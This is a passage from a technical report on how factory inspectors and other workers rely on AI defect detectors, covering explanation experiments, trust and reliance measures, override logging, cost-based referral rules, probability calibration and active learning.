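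A third option is to let the AI pass parts by itself and have a worker check only the 26 or so that it rejects, which would take about two minutes. The worker would save most of the 17 good parts but could not catch a defect that the AI had passed. The worker might also approve some defective parts, as the inspectors in Zug did. Senoner and colleagues did not test this option.

### Radiologists and people recruited online

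Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with 113 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist assessed 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion, and saw either the AI's score alone or the score with a heatmap. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, compared with 82.2% for the AI alone. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. The AI alone found only 71.4% of the lesions, but its balanced accuracy was close to theirs because it raised far fewer false alarms than either group.

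Radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct outputs (82.1%, compared with 72.4% without heatmaps) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8%, compared with 57.7%). Their overall accuracy improved, but so did their tendency to follow the AI when it was wrong. This is weak evidence of harm because the AI was wrong on only five of the 50 images. It does show that over-reliance can rise while accuracy improves, which a plant would miss if it measured accuracy alone.

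The researchers also gave the circuit-board task to people without relevant expertise, recruited on Amazon's online job marketplace, Mechanical Turk. Heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of defects they found by 11.3 points. These gains are close to those of workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. The task probably required little specialist knowledge, because the screen always showed a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Novices might gain much less on a product without such a clear reference.

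### Other evidence from factories

The STAR project compared its defect hints on the Philips shaver prints. Rožanec and colleagues report in their 2022 architecture paper that the most similar labelled image did better than the Grad-CAM heatmap and the anomaly map. Labelling took 30% longer, but precision, the share of prints labelled defective that were defective, tripled. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of defects found, doubled, and the number of unidentified defects fell by more than 80%.

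These improvements are large, but participants must have started at a low level. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so if it tripled, it was at most about 33% without hints. This means at least two of every three prints that participants called defective were good. The inspectors in Zug did much better than that even with only a score, and workers who start at a high level have less to gain.

It is also unclear who took part. The architecture paper gives no number and mentions only "few people" doing lengthy experiments. *Enhancing manual revision in manufacturing with AI-based defect hints* (Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues, 2022), the original study, describes in its abstract two groups with different skills and levels of education, but does not identify either group as inspectors. The images came from a real factory, but the result should not count as evidence about factory workers. It is mainly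 useful as a reason for a plant to test a similar labelled image alongside a heatmap. A year later, Rožanec and colleagues still listed the benefit of such tools to a plant as something researchers had yet to measure.

No replication of the Siemens experiment with factory workers appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent study is from Silverline, where Ünal and colleagues took measurements at the inspection station before and after the whole system was installed. The number of operators needed fell from three to one. Eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the cooker hood 82% less often during inspection, which the researchers interpret as a lighter visual workload.

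The same figure could also mean that operators checked the hood less. A plant would need to know whether they still noticed defects that the detector had failed to mark, which the before-and-after comparison can't show. Nor can the comparison separate the effect of the boxes on the screen from that of the robot, the camera or the new way of working.

### Why other experiments found smaller benefits

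Research outside factories is less encouraging. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of earlier experiments. People who had an AI output and an explanation did better than people working alone, but no better than people who had only the AI output. The second comparison is the one Senoner and colleagues made.

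In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied human-AI combinations in general, using 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (standardised difference −0.23). The losses were in tasks where people had to make a decision, as inspectors do. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

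The score-only group in Zug fits that pattern. By the arithmetic above, its average member overruled the AI about 17 times and was wrong about 13 times. When an AI is accurate, a worker has far more chances to overrule it wrongly than rightly. Workers with heatmaps overruled it only about eight times on average and were wrong about three times. The heatmap made them more selective, which was enough for them to match the AI and perhaps do slightly better.

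In other experiments, explanations made people follow wrong outputs more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021) asked people recruited online to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not improve their results further, but it made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong.

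Numbers can have a similar effect. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model calculated its price were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A technician reading a long list of Shapley values might similarly miss a faulty temperature reading.

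A biased AI can mislead professionals too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital clinicians AI diagnoses, some with heatmaps over the chest X-ray. Explanations added 1.5 points to the clinicians' accuracy when the AI was sound. When the researchers deliberately gave them a biased AI, accuracy fell 11.3 points below the clinicians' unaided level. Heatmaps did not significantly reduce that loss, even though they could reveal that the model was relying on irrelevant parts of the image. Senoner and colleagues suggest that explanations helped less here than in their own experiments because seeing the biased AI lowered the clinicians' trust. Alternatively, the clinicians may have been unable to tell from a heatmap whether a diagnosis was wrong.

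Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how easily a person can check the explanation. An inspector in Zug could compare the marked component with the reference picture and decide within seconds. Someone reading an argument for an answer to a law-school question, however, has to solve the question to know whether the argument is sound. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. People followed fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, but the benefit shrank when checking the explanation took more effort.

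This also helps explain why similar images worked well at Philips, because participants only had to compare two prints. It suggests a limit to heatmaps, which make a false alarm easy to check by marking a spot, but still leave workers to search the whole part for an unmarked defect. The inspectors in Zug did catch such defects, possibly because an anomaly map can show a faint mark on a board whose score is just above the cut-off.

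Expertise matters when the worker needs it to judge the marked spot. Novices could see that a capacitor was missing because the reference picture showed one. But even a radiologist may be unable to tell whether a shadow is a lesion, and a heatmap over the shadow is then more like a second opinion than evidence. An inspector deciding whether a faint flow line in plastic is acceptable faces much the same problem.

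The third condition is how often the AI is right on its own. Suppose that it is right in a share q of cases. An explanation makes workers follow correct outputs more often by a percentage points, and wrong outputs more often by b points. The change in plain accuracy is then

$$\Delta = q\,a-(1-q)\,b$$

In Zug, q was 0.975 and a was 5.1, while b was −10.5 because workers followed fewer wrong outputs. The gain is about 5.2 points, nearly all of it from the first term. For the radiologists, q was 0.90, a was 9.7 and b was 6.9, which gives 8.7 − 0.7 = 8.0 points. The heatmap increased over-reliance but still improved plain accuracy, because the AI was usually right.

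This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If following a wrong output were about 13 times as harmful as overruling a correct one, the radiologists' gain would disappear. Missing a defect in a brake part could easily be that much more harmful than a needless second inspection. The gain also shrinks as the AI gets worse, so drift could make a helpful explanation harmful even if the display stays the same.

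### A test that a plant can run

A plant can adapt the Siemens design to its own parts. It needs to collect workers' decisions under at least three conditions: with no AI, with the AI output only, and with the output and an explanation. It also needs to compare these with the AI alone, which requires no workers because engineers can apply the planned cut-off to the stored scores. If the plant is considering having workers check only the AI's alarms, it needs to test that as a separate condition.

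The pictures should come from recent production and include every common variant. Someone who hasn't seen the AI output has to determine the right answer for each part, preferably with an electrical or mechanical test. If the standard is a matter of judgement, two experienced inspectors can label the part separately and a third can settle disagreements.

The test also needs more AI errors than the five in Zug. A set of 200 pictures could contain ten defects that the AI passed and ten good parts that it flagged. These should be real errors, with their original scores and heatmaps, because an invented heatmap may be wrong in ways that are too easy to spot. Customer returns and final-test failures are good sources of defects that the AI missed. Workers should know beforehand that some outputs will be wrong and that nobody will use the results to appraise individual workers.

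With 20 errors in 200 pictures, the AI looks worse than it is in production. The analyst can correct for this by calculating two rates separately, f for correct outputs that workers followed and o for wrong outputs that they overruled, and combining them with the AI's real accuracy:

$$\text{expected accuracy}=q\,f+(1-q)\,o$$

For example, workers who follow 98% of correct outputs and overrule 80% of wrong ones are right 96.2% of the time in the test. If the AI is right 97.5% of the time in production, they can be expected to be right 97.6% of the time there. The analyst should calculate this separately for good and defective parts, since errors on each have different consequences. The correction assumes that workers behave the same way when AI errors are rare, which the plant can check only in a longer trial.

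Few plants have enough inspectors to compare separate groups. The Siemens results imply a standard deviation of about 7.5 points between workers in the same group. A plant would therefore need about 16 workers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one in Zug, and about 100 per group for a gain of 3 points. In a small plant, it is better for each inspector to work under every condition in random order, with a different set of pictures each time, because this removes most of the variation between people. Leaving a week between sessions makes inspectors less likely to carry viewing habits learned from the heatmaps into the next condition.

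Before the first session, the plant should write down what it will count: missed defects, rejected good parts, correct outputs overruled, wrong outputs followed and time. It should keep slow workers in the results and count their unfinished parts as unfinished. It should also put a price on each type of error, so that it can compare the conditions by their cost per 1,000 parts:

$$\text{cost}=c_m\times\text{missed defects}+c_r\times\text{good parts rejected}+c_t\times\text{minutes worked}$$

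If workers make better decisions with the explanation than with the score alone, but having them use it costs more than running the AI alone, the plant has a reason to automate the routine decisions and keep its inspectors for the difficult ones. If workers follow more of the AI's wrong outputs with the explanation than without it, the plant should change the display before installing it, even if overall accuracy has improved.

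A condition that passes this test should then run on one line for several weeks, at the normal defect rate and over full shifts. Inspectors also need to keep seeing parts that the AI has passed. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes how a team inspecting sensors for a particle detector added 10% of the normal images to those that its program had flagged. The team expected inspectors who saw only flagged images to approve every flag. At the rates from Zug and with 1% of parts defective, such a sample would contain only about one missed defect for every 14,000 parts produced, so it can supplement the test that uses known AI errors but can't replace it.

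## Measuring trust and reliance

A trust questionnaire takes a few minutes, while a reliance test needs parts for which the right answer is already known. Many studies therefore measure only trust, although one can be high while the other is low. An inspector who trusts a detector may still check every part because the procedure requires it, and one who distrusts it may follow it because there is no time for a second look. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. They review 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Novices took part in 20 of them, and the experiments did not share a single definition of appropriate reliance.

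### What a trust questionnaire measures

The 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 is one of the most widely used trust scales. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements express trust, for example that the system is dependable, that it is reliable and that the respondent is confident in it. The other five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the respondent is wary of it. Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve.

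Some of the scale's items suit a factory badly. Few inspectors would call a defect detector deceptive, whatever they think of its alarms, and familiarity with the system, another item, grows with time at the station however well the detector works. The Trust Of Automated Systems Test, a newer scale, scores how well people think they understand a system separately from how well they think it performs. Separate scores are useful when a plant adds an explanation, because it could raise the understanding score without giving workers any reason to raise the performance score.

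None of these scales has a correct score, so an average of 5.5 out of 7 may be too high for one detector and too low for another. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried to solve this by comparing ratings with the accuracy each person had seen. Their 418 participants were members of the UK public, not factory workers. Each judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, which came with a malignancy score, a reliability score and a heatmap. Participants found it hard to separate their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy. The set of cases they saw explained far more of the variation in the results than what the researchers had told them about the AI beforehand. If a plant surveys two shifts after different production runs, any difference in their ratings may therefore come from the runs.

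### Two measures of reliance

To judge reliance, a researcher has to know the worker's own opinion of a part before the AI output appears, the output itself, and the right answer. The worker judges the part, sees the output and then makes a final decision. If the choice is to pass or reject and the two disagree at first, one of them must be right. This gives two measures:

$$\text{switching share}=\frac{\text{cases in which the worker switched to the AI's answer}}{\text{cases in which the worker was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

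$$\text{holding share}=\frac{\text{cases in which the worker held firm}}{\text{cases in which the worker was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people who were initially wrong switch to the AI's correct advice, and a low share indicates under-reliance. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people who were initially right keep their decision when the AI's advice is wrong, and a low share indicates over-reliance.

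Suppose an inspector judges 200 parts. On 170 of them, her first answer and the AI's are both right. On 20, her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. She switches to the AI's answer on 15 of these, so her switching share is 15/20 = 0.75. On the remaining 10, her first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. She keeps to her own answer on 6, so her holding share is 6/10 = 0.60. The table lists her as inspector A, alongside two invented colleagues who make the same first judgements but respond differently to the AI.

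| | Inspector A | Inspector B | Inspector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when first wrong and AI right | 15 of 20 (0.75) | 10 of 20 (0.50) | 20 of 20 (1.00) |
| Held firm when first right and AI wrong | 6 of 10 (0.60) | 1 of 10 (0.10) | 0 of 10 (0.00) |
| Final decisions that agree with the AI | 94.5% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Final decisions that are right | 95.5% | 90.5% | 95.0% |

A and B have the same agreement rate, but B makes 19 wrong decisions and A makes only 9. Without the AI, each inspector would have been right on 180 of the 200 parts (90%), so B has gained almost nothing from it. C has stopped judging and still does nearly as well as A, because this AI is right 95% of the time.

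*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways researchers define over-reliance, which give different results here. If it means accepting outputs more often than the AI is right, only C is over-reliant. If it means accepting wrong outputs more readily than right ones, nobody is, since even B accepted 90% of the wrong outputs and 95% of the right ones. The third definition compares how often people give up a right answer for a wrong output with how often they give up a wrong answer for a right one. B did the first in 90% of cases and the second in 50%, so only this definition identifies B's problem.

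Both shares come from small counts. If the holding share is 6 of 10, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.83, so a plant should pool several inspectors' results before drawing conclusions. Asking for a first judgement also changes behaviour. Ventura and colleagues cite experiments in which people over-relied on the AI's advice less when they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. The holding share is therefore likely to be higher in a test than on a line where the output appears immediately. The Siemens workers in Zug saw the score from the start, so their override rates cannot distinguish workers the AI had persuaded from those who had reached the same answer alone.

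Planners rarely accept or reject a forecast outright. A planner who first expects 1,000 orders, sees a forecast of 1,200 and settles on 1,150 has moved 150 of the 200 units towards the AI, giving its forecast a weight of 0.75. To judge whether the adjustment improved the estimate, the plant needs to compare the planner's final figure with actual demand as well as with the forecast.

### Ratings and intentions in recent studies

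Text beside a heatmap can raise trust ratings even when there is no evidence that the system deserves them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanation graphics, each once alone and once with text about it written by a large language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They recruited participants online and did not look for factory workers, although two of the graphics concerned manufacturing (a heatmap on a circuit board and a plot of Shapley values for a quality model).

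After each graphic, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points, from 3.61, and perceived trust by 0.26 points, from 3.76. Understanding rose most for the circuit board (0.53 points), but the differences between graphics could be due to chance. The gains were almost the same among the 75 of 128 participants who passed every attention check.

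Participants made no decisions about the cases, and nobody tested their understanding or whether they could spot a wrong prediction, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra trust was warranted. Some of the text also read like a recommendation. The researchers had told the language model to include accuracy improvements from the source studies, and its text for the circuit board quoted the accuracy gain from Zug. Reading that might increase people's trust in a prediction without helping them understand the heatmap.

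Trust rose mainly among participants who also felt they understood more. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that this feeling could be real understanding or an illusion created by a plausible text. They recommend comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of actual reliance where the stakes are high.

Figliè and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by asking people what they would do. Their 134 participants were managers, not line workers, in manufacturing and related industries, and most were responsible for operations or production. They worked online with a year of simulated machine data, using either a chatbot built on GPT-4o or a dashboard of charts and filters. Everyone did the same three tasks in order of difficulty, starting with finding the day of lowest consumption.

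| Task | Accuracy score, chatbot / dashboard | Time, chatbot / dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.93 / 0.86 | 81 s / 118 s |
| Middle | 0.87 / 0.83 | 209 s / 181 s |
| Hardest | 0.47 / 0.50 | 380 s / 339 s |

The chatbot clearly saved time on the easiest task, but not on the other two. Neither interface was reliably more accurate overall. Managers reported a lower mental workload with the chatbot, though this advantage more than halved between the easiest and hardest tasks. Because the order never changed, practice with the dashboard may account for part of that.

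The lower workload did not make managers more willing to rely on the chatbot. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they would act solely on the information they had received. The chatbot group was more willing to act after checking the information with another analytical tool. These are intentions, and the study did not measure how often managers accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot. That would have been the most useful thing to know about the hardest task, where both groups scored only about half the possible points.

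In a much smaller study, *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026), three experienced press-line operators from a car-industry plant made maintenance decisions at a simulated control panel. One version displayed only warnings and error codes. The other added the cause, an indication of confidence and a recommended action. The operators dealt with four anomalies in each version, based on sensor data from a hydraulic press. Apak recorded response time, accuracy, workload and scores on the Jian scale.

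According to Apak, the operators' trust was steadier with the explanations, and they put less effort into interpreting the warnings. The paper gives no scores, and the same four anomalies appeared in both versions, so the operators may simply have recognised them the second time. The participants were real factory workers, but there were only three of them and they used a simulated panel, so the results can only suggest what to look for in a larger study. One observation worth following up is that operators could react badly even to a correct warning if it disrupted the flow of work, which a plant could easily mistake for distrust of the model.

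### How errors change trust

An error lowers trust only if somebody notices it. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, studied this outside the factory, with 218 online participants who judged job applicants. Each participant read six CVs, each with a computed suitability score. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% below the applicant's true suitability. Half the participants also saw explanations of the scores.

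When the system's scores were inaccurate, people trusted it less and their own ratings moved further from its scores. In the statistical analysis, violated expectations accounted for the whole drop in trust and part of the change in behaviour. For example, a participant who had read a strong CV expected a high score and was surprised by a low one. The researchers had registered a different order of causes and adopted this one while writing the paper, so the explanation is plausible but still needs to be tested in a new study.

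Explanations made little difference when the score was accurate, but when it was wrong, participants who saw an explanation stayed closer to it. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected explanations to help people spot the errors, since one that conflicts with the CV should expose the mistake, but the explanations seem to have made the wrong score more convincing. This result differs from the one in Zug, where workers could compare the marked component with a picture of a faultless board.

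In visual inspection, workers notice false alarms much sooner than missed defects. The operator at Silverline sees within seconds that an alarm on a white hood comes from an icon, but may learn of a missed scratch only after a customer complains, or never. Workers' trust will therefore tend to depend on the false-alarm rate, even when missed defects cost more. If a plant lowers the detector's sensitivity to stop the false alarms, trust could rise while more defects get through.

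Experience alone does not necessarily correct this. In a study by Ventura and colleagues, participants' judgements did not match the AI's performance any better as they worked through 15 cases, although the researchers had expected them to. The participants never learned which predictions were right, much like an inspector who is not told later test results. The researchers also compared ways of introducing the AI, and only one reliably affected how well participants' ratings of individual cases matched its performance. That introduction warned them that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction. A plant could give a similar warning about reflections or a new part variant.

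### Overrides outside the laboratory

Company records show overrides under normal working conditions, including time pressure. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied packers in Alibaba Group warehouses, where an algorithm prescribes which items go into which box and in what order. The packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Imdahl, summarising the study in a presentation, adds that when packers changed the box, they chose a larger one roughly three-quarters of the time.

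Packing took longer on average when packers departed from the algorithm's instructions. Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for these departures. Sometimes packers had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times they could not, or did not want to, follow a complicated instruction exactly. An algorithm can plan to fill a box to the last centimetre, but a person may struggle to pack it that way.

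The researchers changed only the algorithm. The new version predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, workers switched to larger boxes for 23.8% of the targeted packages, down from 29.5%, and the average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5%. Workers overrode the algorithm less often because its instructions had become easier to follow, but a manager looking only at the override rate could have mistaken this for growing trust. The time saved is better evidence than the drop in overrides that the change was worthwhile.

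Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) found a similar mixture at a large European online retailer. In two field experiments covering around 700,000 products, some of the staff's changes to algorithmic prices improved the company's results and others harmed them. Another algorithm could predict which changes would be useful, so the company could accept those and block the rest. Blocking would be harder to defend on an inspection line, where a worker may be the only person to have seen the defect. A plant could instead use the predictions to decide when to ask for a second opinion.

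Neither study took place in a factory. Warehouse packers and pricing staff can see or calculate the effect of an override fairly soon, whereas an inspector who wrongly passes a part may not find out for months. Factories can still use the warehouse study's sound method of checking the reason for an override and its result before calling it under-reliance.

### The dispute over trust as a target

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to the aim of matching people's trust to a system's reliability. The aim assumes that each output has a right answer, that the standard for judging it stays the same, and that everyone already knows the goals and the options. They accept these assumptions for well-defined problems but reject them when people still have to work out what they want and what could happen. People can also cope with uncertainty without following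 advice, by applying a rule, sticking to a routine or proceeding in small steps.

Circuit-board inspection is a well-defined problem because a test can show whether the board works. Repairing a production schedule after a late delivery is less well defined. The planner may call the customer, split the order or wait an hour for news from the supplier. None of these counts as following or overruling the software's plan, and there is no way to know how a rejected plan would have turned out. The switching and holding shares are therefore meaningless for schedule repair, but a plant can still record which options the planner considered and whether the software had the right goals and constraints.

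One reply is that the concept only needs a more precise definition, such as one that measures reliance against the best decision available given known costs and probabilities. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only after someone has settled what the problem is. They also concede that people find it hard to call a decision good when it ended badly, so judging the process instead of the outcome goes against habit.

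Despite their objection, there is still a case for measuring reliance in inspection, and questionnaires still have a use. A log can show that the night shift overrules twice as many alarms as the day shift, but it takes a questionnaire or a conversation to learn that the night shift has had trouble with reflections. Giving feedback can alter trust, so the date any new feedback button was introduced should be recorded beside the scores.

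### What a plant should log

An ordinary production log contains only the AI output and the final decision, which is only enough to calculate an agreement rate. The plant needs a fuller record to distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance.

| Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Part, variant, AI score, cut-off and model version | Shows what the AI output was and which model produced it |
| Explanation on the screen | Allows a comparison with parts judged without it |
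| Worker's first judgement, for a random sample of parts | Shows whether the output changed the worker's mind |
| Final decision and time taken | Shows whether the worker followed the output, and how quickly |
| Reason for an override, from a short list | Separates knowledge the AI lacked from an instruction that was hard to follow |
| Right answer, with the test and its date | Shows who was right |

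The last entry is the hardest to fill because plants tend to recheck the parts they reject and ship the ones they pass. Rechecking can show that a worker followed a false alarm, but not that a worker overruled a correct one, because the worker passed that part and it left the line. The plant should send parts on which a worker overruled an alarm for an independent test, along with a random sample of those that both the worker and the AI passed.

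If the AI is wrong on 2.5% of parts, as it was in Zug, the plant needs about 2,000 first judgements to collect 50 wrong outputs. At five seconds a part, this takes less than three hours of work, which several inspectors can share over a few weeks. At a normal defect rate, nearly all of those 50 will be false alarms, so the plant still needs the separate test with known AI errors to cover missed defects.

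The plant can then count four outcomes separately for alarms and for passed parts. If workers often abandon a correct first judgement to follow a wrong AI output, they are over-relying, and the plant should look at the explanation, the time allowed per part and any pressure to keep up with the line. If they often keep a wrong first judgement when the AI is right, they are under-relying, perhaps because of earlier false alarms. Overrides that later prove right are not worker errors, and the recorded reasons may show what information the model lacks. When the worker and the AI independently make the same mistake, it is not included in either the over-reliance or the under-reliance share. Better lighting, a clearer defect standard or new training images are more likely to fix it than changing how much workers trust the system.

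## Choosing which cases to put to workers

Workers have time to judge only some of the cases an AI system handles, so the plant needs a rule for choosing them. The plant may ask a worker about a part because an automatic decision would be too risky (referral) or because the worker's label would improve the model (active learning). A referral has to happen while the part is waiting, and the answer determines what happens to the part. An active learning question can wait until the end of the shift, when the part may have left the plant. A single rule is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes well.

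### A referral rule based on costs

Suppose a missed defect costs €200, a scrapped good part €10 and a review €0.50. The model gives each part a calibrated probability p of being defective. Passing the part automatically then costs €200p on average, and rejecting it costs €10(1 − p). If the reviewer never makes a mistake, a review costs €0.50 whatever p is. Review is cheaper than passing the part when p is above 0.50/200 = 0.25%, and cheaper than rejecting it when p is below 1 − 0.50/10 = 95%. The plant should send the reviewer every part with p between these limits.

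Real reviewers do make mistakes. One who misses 7% of defects and rejects 0.4% of good parts, about the same rates as the heatmap group in Zug, adds the cost of those errors to each review:

$$0.50+0.07\times 200p+0.004\times 10(1-p)=0.54+13.96p$$

The range for referral then shrinks to between about 0.29% and 39%.

| Probability of a defect | Cost of passing | Cost of rejecting | Cost of review | Cheapest |
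|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €0.20 | €9.99 | €0.55 | Pass |
| 1% | €2.00 | €9.90 | €0.68 | Review |
| 5% | €10.00 | €9.50 | €1.24 | Review |
| 30% | €60.00 | €7.00 | €4.73 | Review |
| 50% | €100.00 | €5.00 | €7.52 | Reject |

The upper limit falls so far because reviewing a part that is probably defective can save at most the €10 lost by scrapping a good part, while a mistake costs €200. A review saves most when p is about 5%, where passing and rejecting cost nearly the same. If the range contains more parts than reviewers can handle, they should start with those with the largest saving, not those closest to 50%.

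A plant can put in its own figures. If a missed defect costs c_m, a scrapped good part c_s and a review c_r, and the reviewer misses a share m of defects and rejects a share r of good parts, the limits are

$$p_{\text{low}}=\frac{c_r+r\,c_s}{(1-m)\,c_m+r\,c_s}\qquad p_{\text{high}}=\frac{(1-r)\,c_s-c_r}{m\,c_m+(1-r)\,c_s}$$

These formulas assume that the reviewer's errors do not depend on the model's score. That is often untrue, because a faint mark that gets a middling score may also be hard for a person to judge. If the reviewer missed 20% of the defects among referred parts, the range would run from 0.34% to 19%, with the lower limit almost unchanged and the upper one halved. The plant should therefore measure its reviewers' error rates on parts with middling scores, since rates from ordinary production would be too low.

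If an evaluation leaves out the cost of review, a model can lower its apparent risk simply by abstaining more often. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), which compares models for inspecting power lines from drones, counts that cost alongside missed defects and false alarms. Some of the models it compares output only a word, such as "defective", with no score. A plant cannot apply the referral rule to such a model unless it finds another measure of confidence.

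Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea of models that can decline to decide back to 1970 and distinguish two reasons for handing over a case. The case may be ambiguous, lying between classes the model knows, or novel, meaning unlike the training data. The cost rule covers only ambiguity, so for new component variants the plant needs a second rule that refers any part whose image is too far from the training images, whatever its score.

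### Making the probabilities match reality

The rule works only if about 1 in 100 of the parts that the model scores at 1% is in fact defective. To calibrate a model, engineers set aside labelled parts that it has not trained on, record its score for each one and fit a curve that turns scores into observed frequencies. Rožanec, Bizjak and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection*, compared several such methods on the Philips shaver logos. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve:

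$$P(\text{defective}\mid f)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(Af+B)}$$

Here f is the raw score, and a program chooses the A and B that best fit the set-aside parts. If A is −6 and B is 4, a raw score of 0.9 becomes a probability of 80%, and 0.1 becomes 3%. Temperature scaling divides the network's output by a single number before converting it to a probability. Dividing by 2 turns an overconfident 99% into 91%. Histogram calibration sorts the parts into bands by score and replaces each score with the share of defective parts in its band.

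A reliability diagram plots the predicted probability in each band against the share of parts that turned out to be defective. The expected calibration error summarises the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert o_b-\bar p_b\rvert$$

Band b contains n_b of the N parts, o_b is the observed share of defects in the band and p̄_b is the average predicted probability. On a good line nearly all parts fall into the lowest band, so a small average error can occur alongside a serious error near the limit for passing a part. Checking that limit takes many labels. Even if 1,000 parts below it have no defects, the true defect rate among such parts could still be as high as 0.3%.

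Miscalibration can be expensive. Suppose the model predicts a 0.2% chance of a defect for parts of which 2% are defective. The rule passes them all, at an actual cost of €4.00 each, when a review would have cost €0.82. Passing 1,000 such parts costs about €3,200 more than reviewing them. The opposite error costs less but wastes the reviewer's time. If the model predicts a 1% chance for parts of which only 0.1% are defective, the plant spends €0.55 on each review to avoid an expected loss of €0.20.

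A common cause of miscalibrated probabilities is a calibration set with too many defects. Engineers often collect equal numbers of good and defective parts, whereas the line may produce one defect in a hundred parts. The correction multiplies a part's odds of being defective by the odds of a defect on the line, then divides by the odds in the set. A part with a 20% probability in the balanced set has odds of 0.25. On the line, its odds are 0.25 × 1/99, which is a probability of about 0.25%. Without the correction, the plant would refer this part to a worker, although its probability is actually at the lower limit. The calculation assumes that defects on the line look like those in the set.

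Adjusting a cut-off on raw scores by trial and error is no substitute. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) chose the cut-off that gave the best balanced accuracy on a separate set of images. For its top-ranked method, the chosen cut-off ranged from 0.42 to 0.78, depending on how the images were divided. Balanced accuracy also leaves out the costs of the two kinds of error.

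Calibration can also show that a model is not ready to work unattended. Rožanec and colleagues let the model label a print by itself if its calibrated probability for one class reached 95%. Even in the most favourable set-up, only about 4% of prints qualified, and about 97% of those labels were right. With the invented costs, a print could pass without review only if its probability of being good was at least 99.7%. No print reached even 99%, so none could pass without review.

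The same researchers proposed calibration measures that need no new labels because they treat the model's own predictions as the truth. These measures correlated moderately with the expected calibration error (0.50 to 0.61). They may give an early warning between checks, but they can't reveal that a model is confidently wrong, because they count its mistakes as correct.

### Choosing cases that teach the model

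Most selection rules for active learning start from uncertainty. For a choice between good and defective, a common measure is binary entropy:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy is 1 bit when the probability is 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%, and it is the same at 10% as at 90%. A part at 50% therefore comes first in the queue for labelling, although with the imperfect reviewer above, scrapping it without a review is cheaper. A part at 1% comes near the end of that queue, but under the cost rule it is sent for review. The plant can follow both rules by scrapping the 50% part and saving its photograph for an inspector to label later.

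Entropy does not distinguish an ambiguous part from one the model has too little training data to classify. Query by committee trains several models and selects the parts on which they disagree. If two models both give a part a probability of 50%, the part itself may be borderline. If one gives another part 1% and the other gives it 99%, the average is also 50%, but each model is confident and at least one must be wrong, so a label is more likely to help. Subtracting the models' average entropy from the entropy of their average probability measures this disagreement, giving 0 bits for the first part and 0.92 for the second. However, the plant has to train and run several models.

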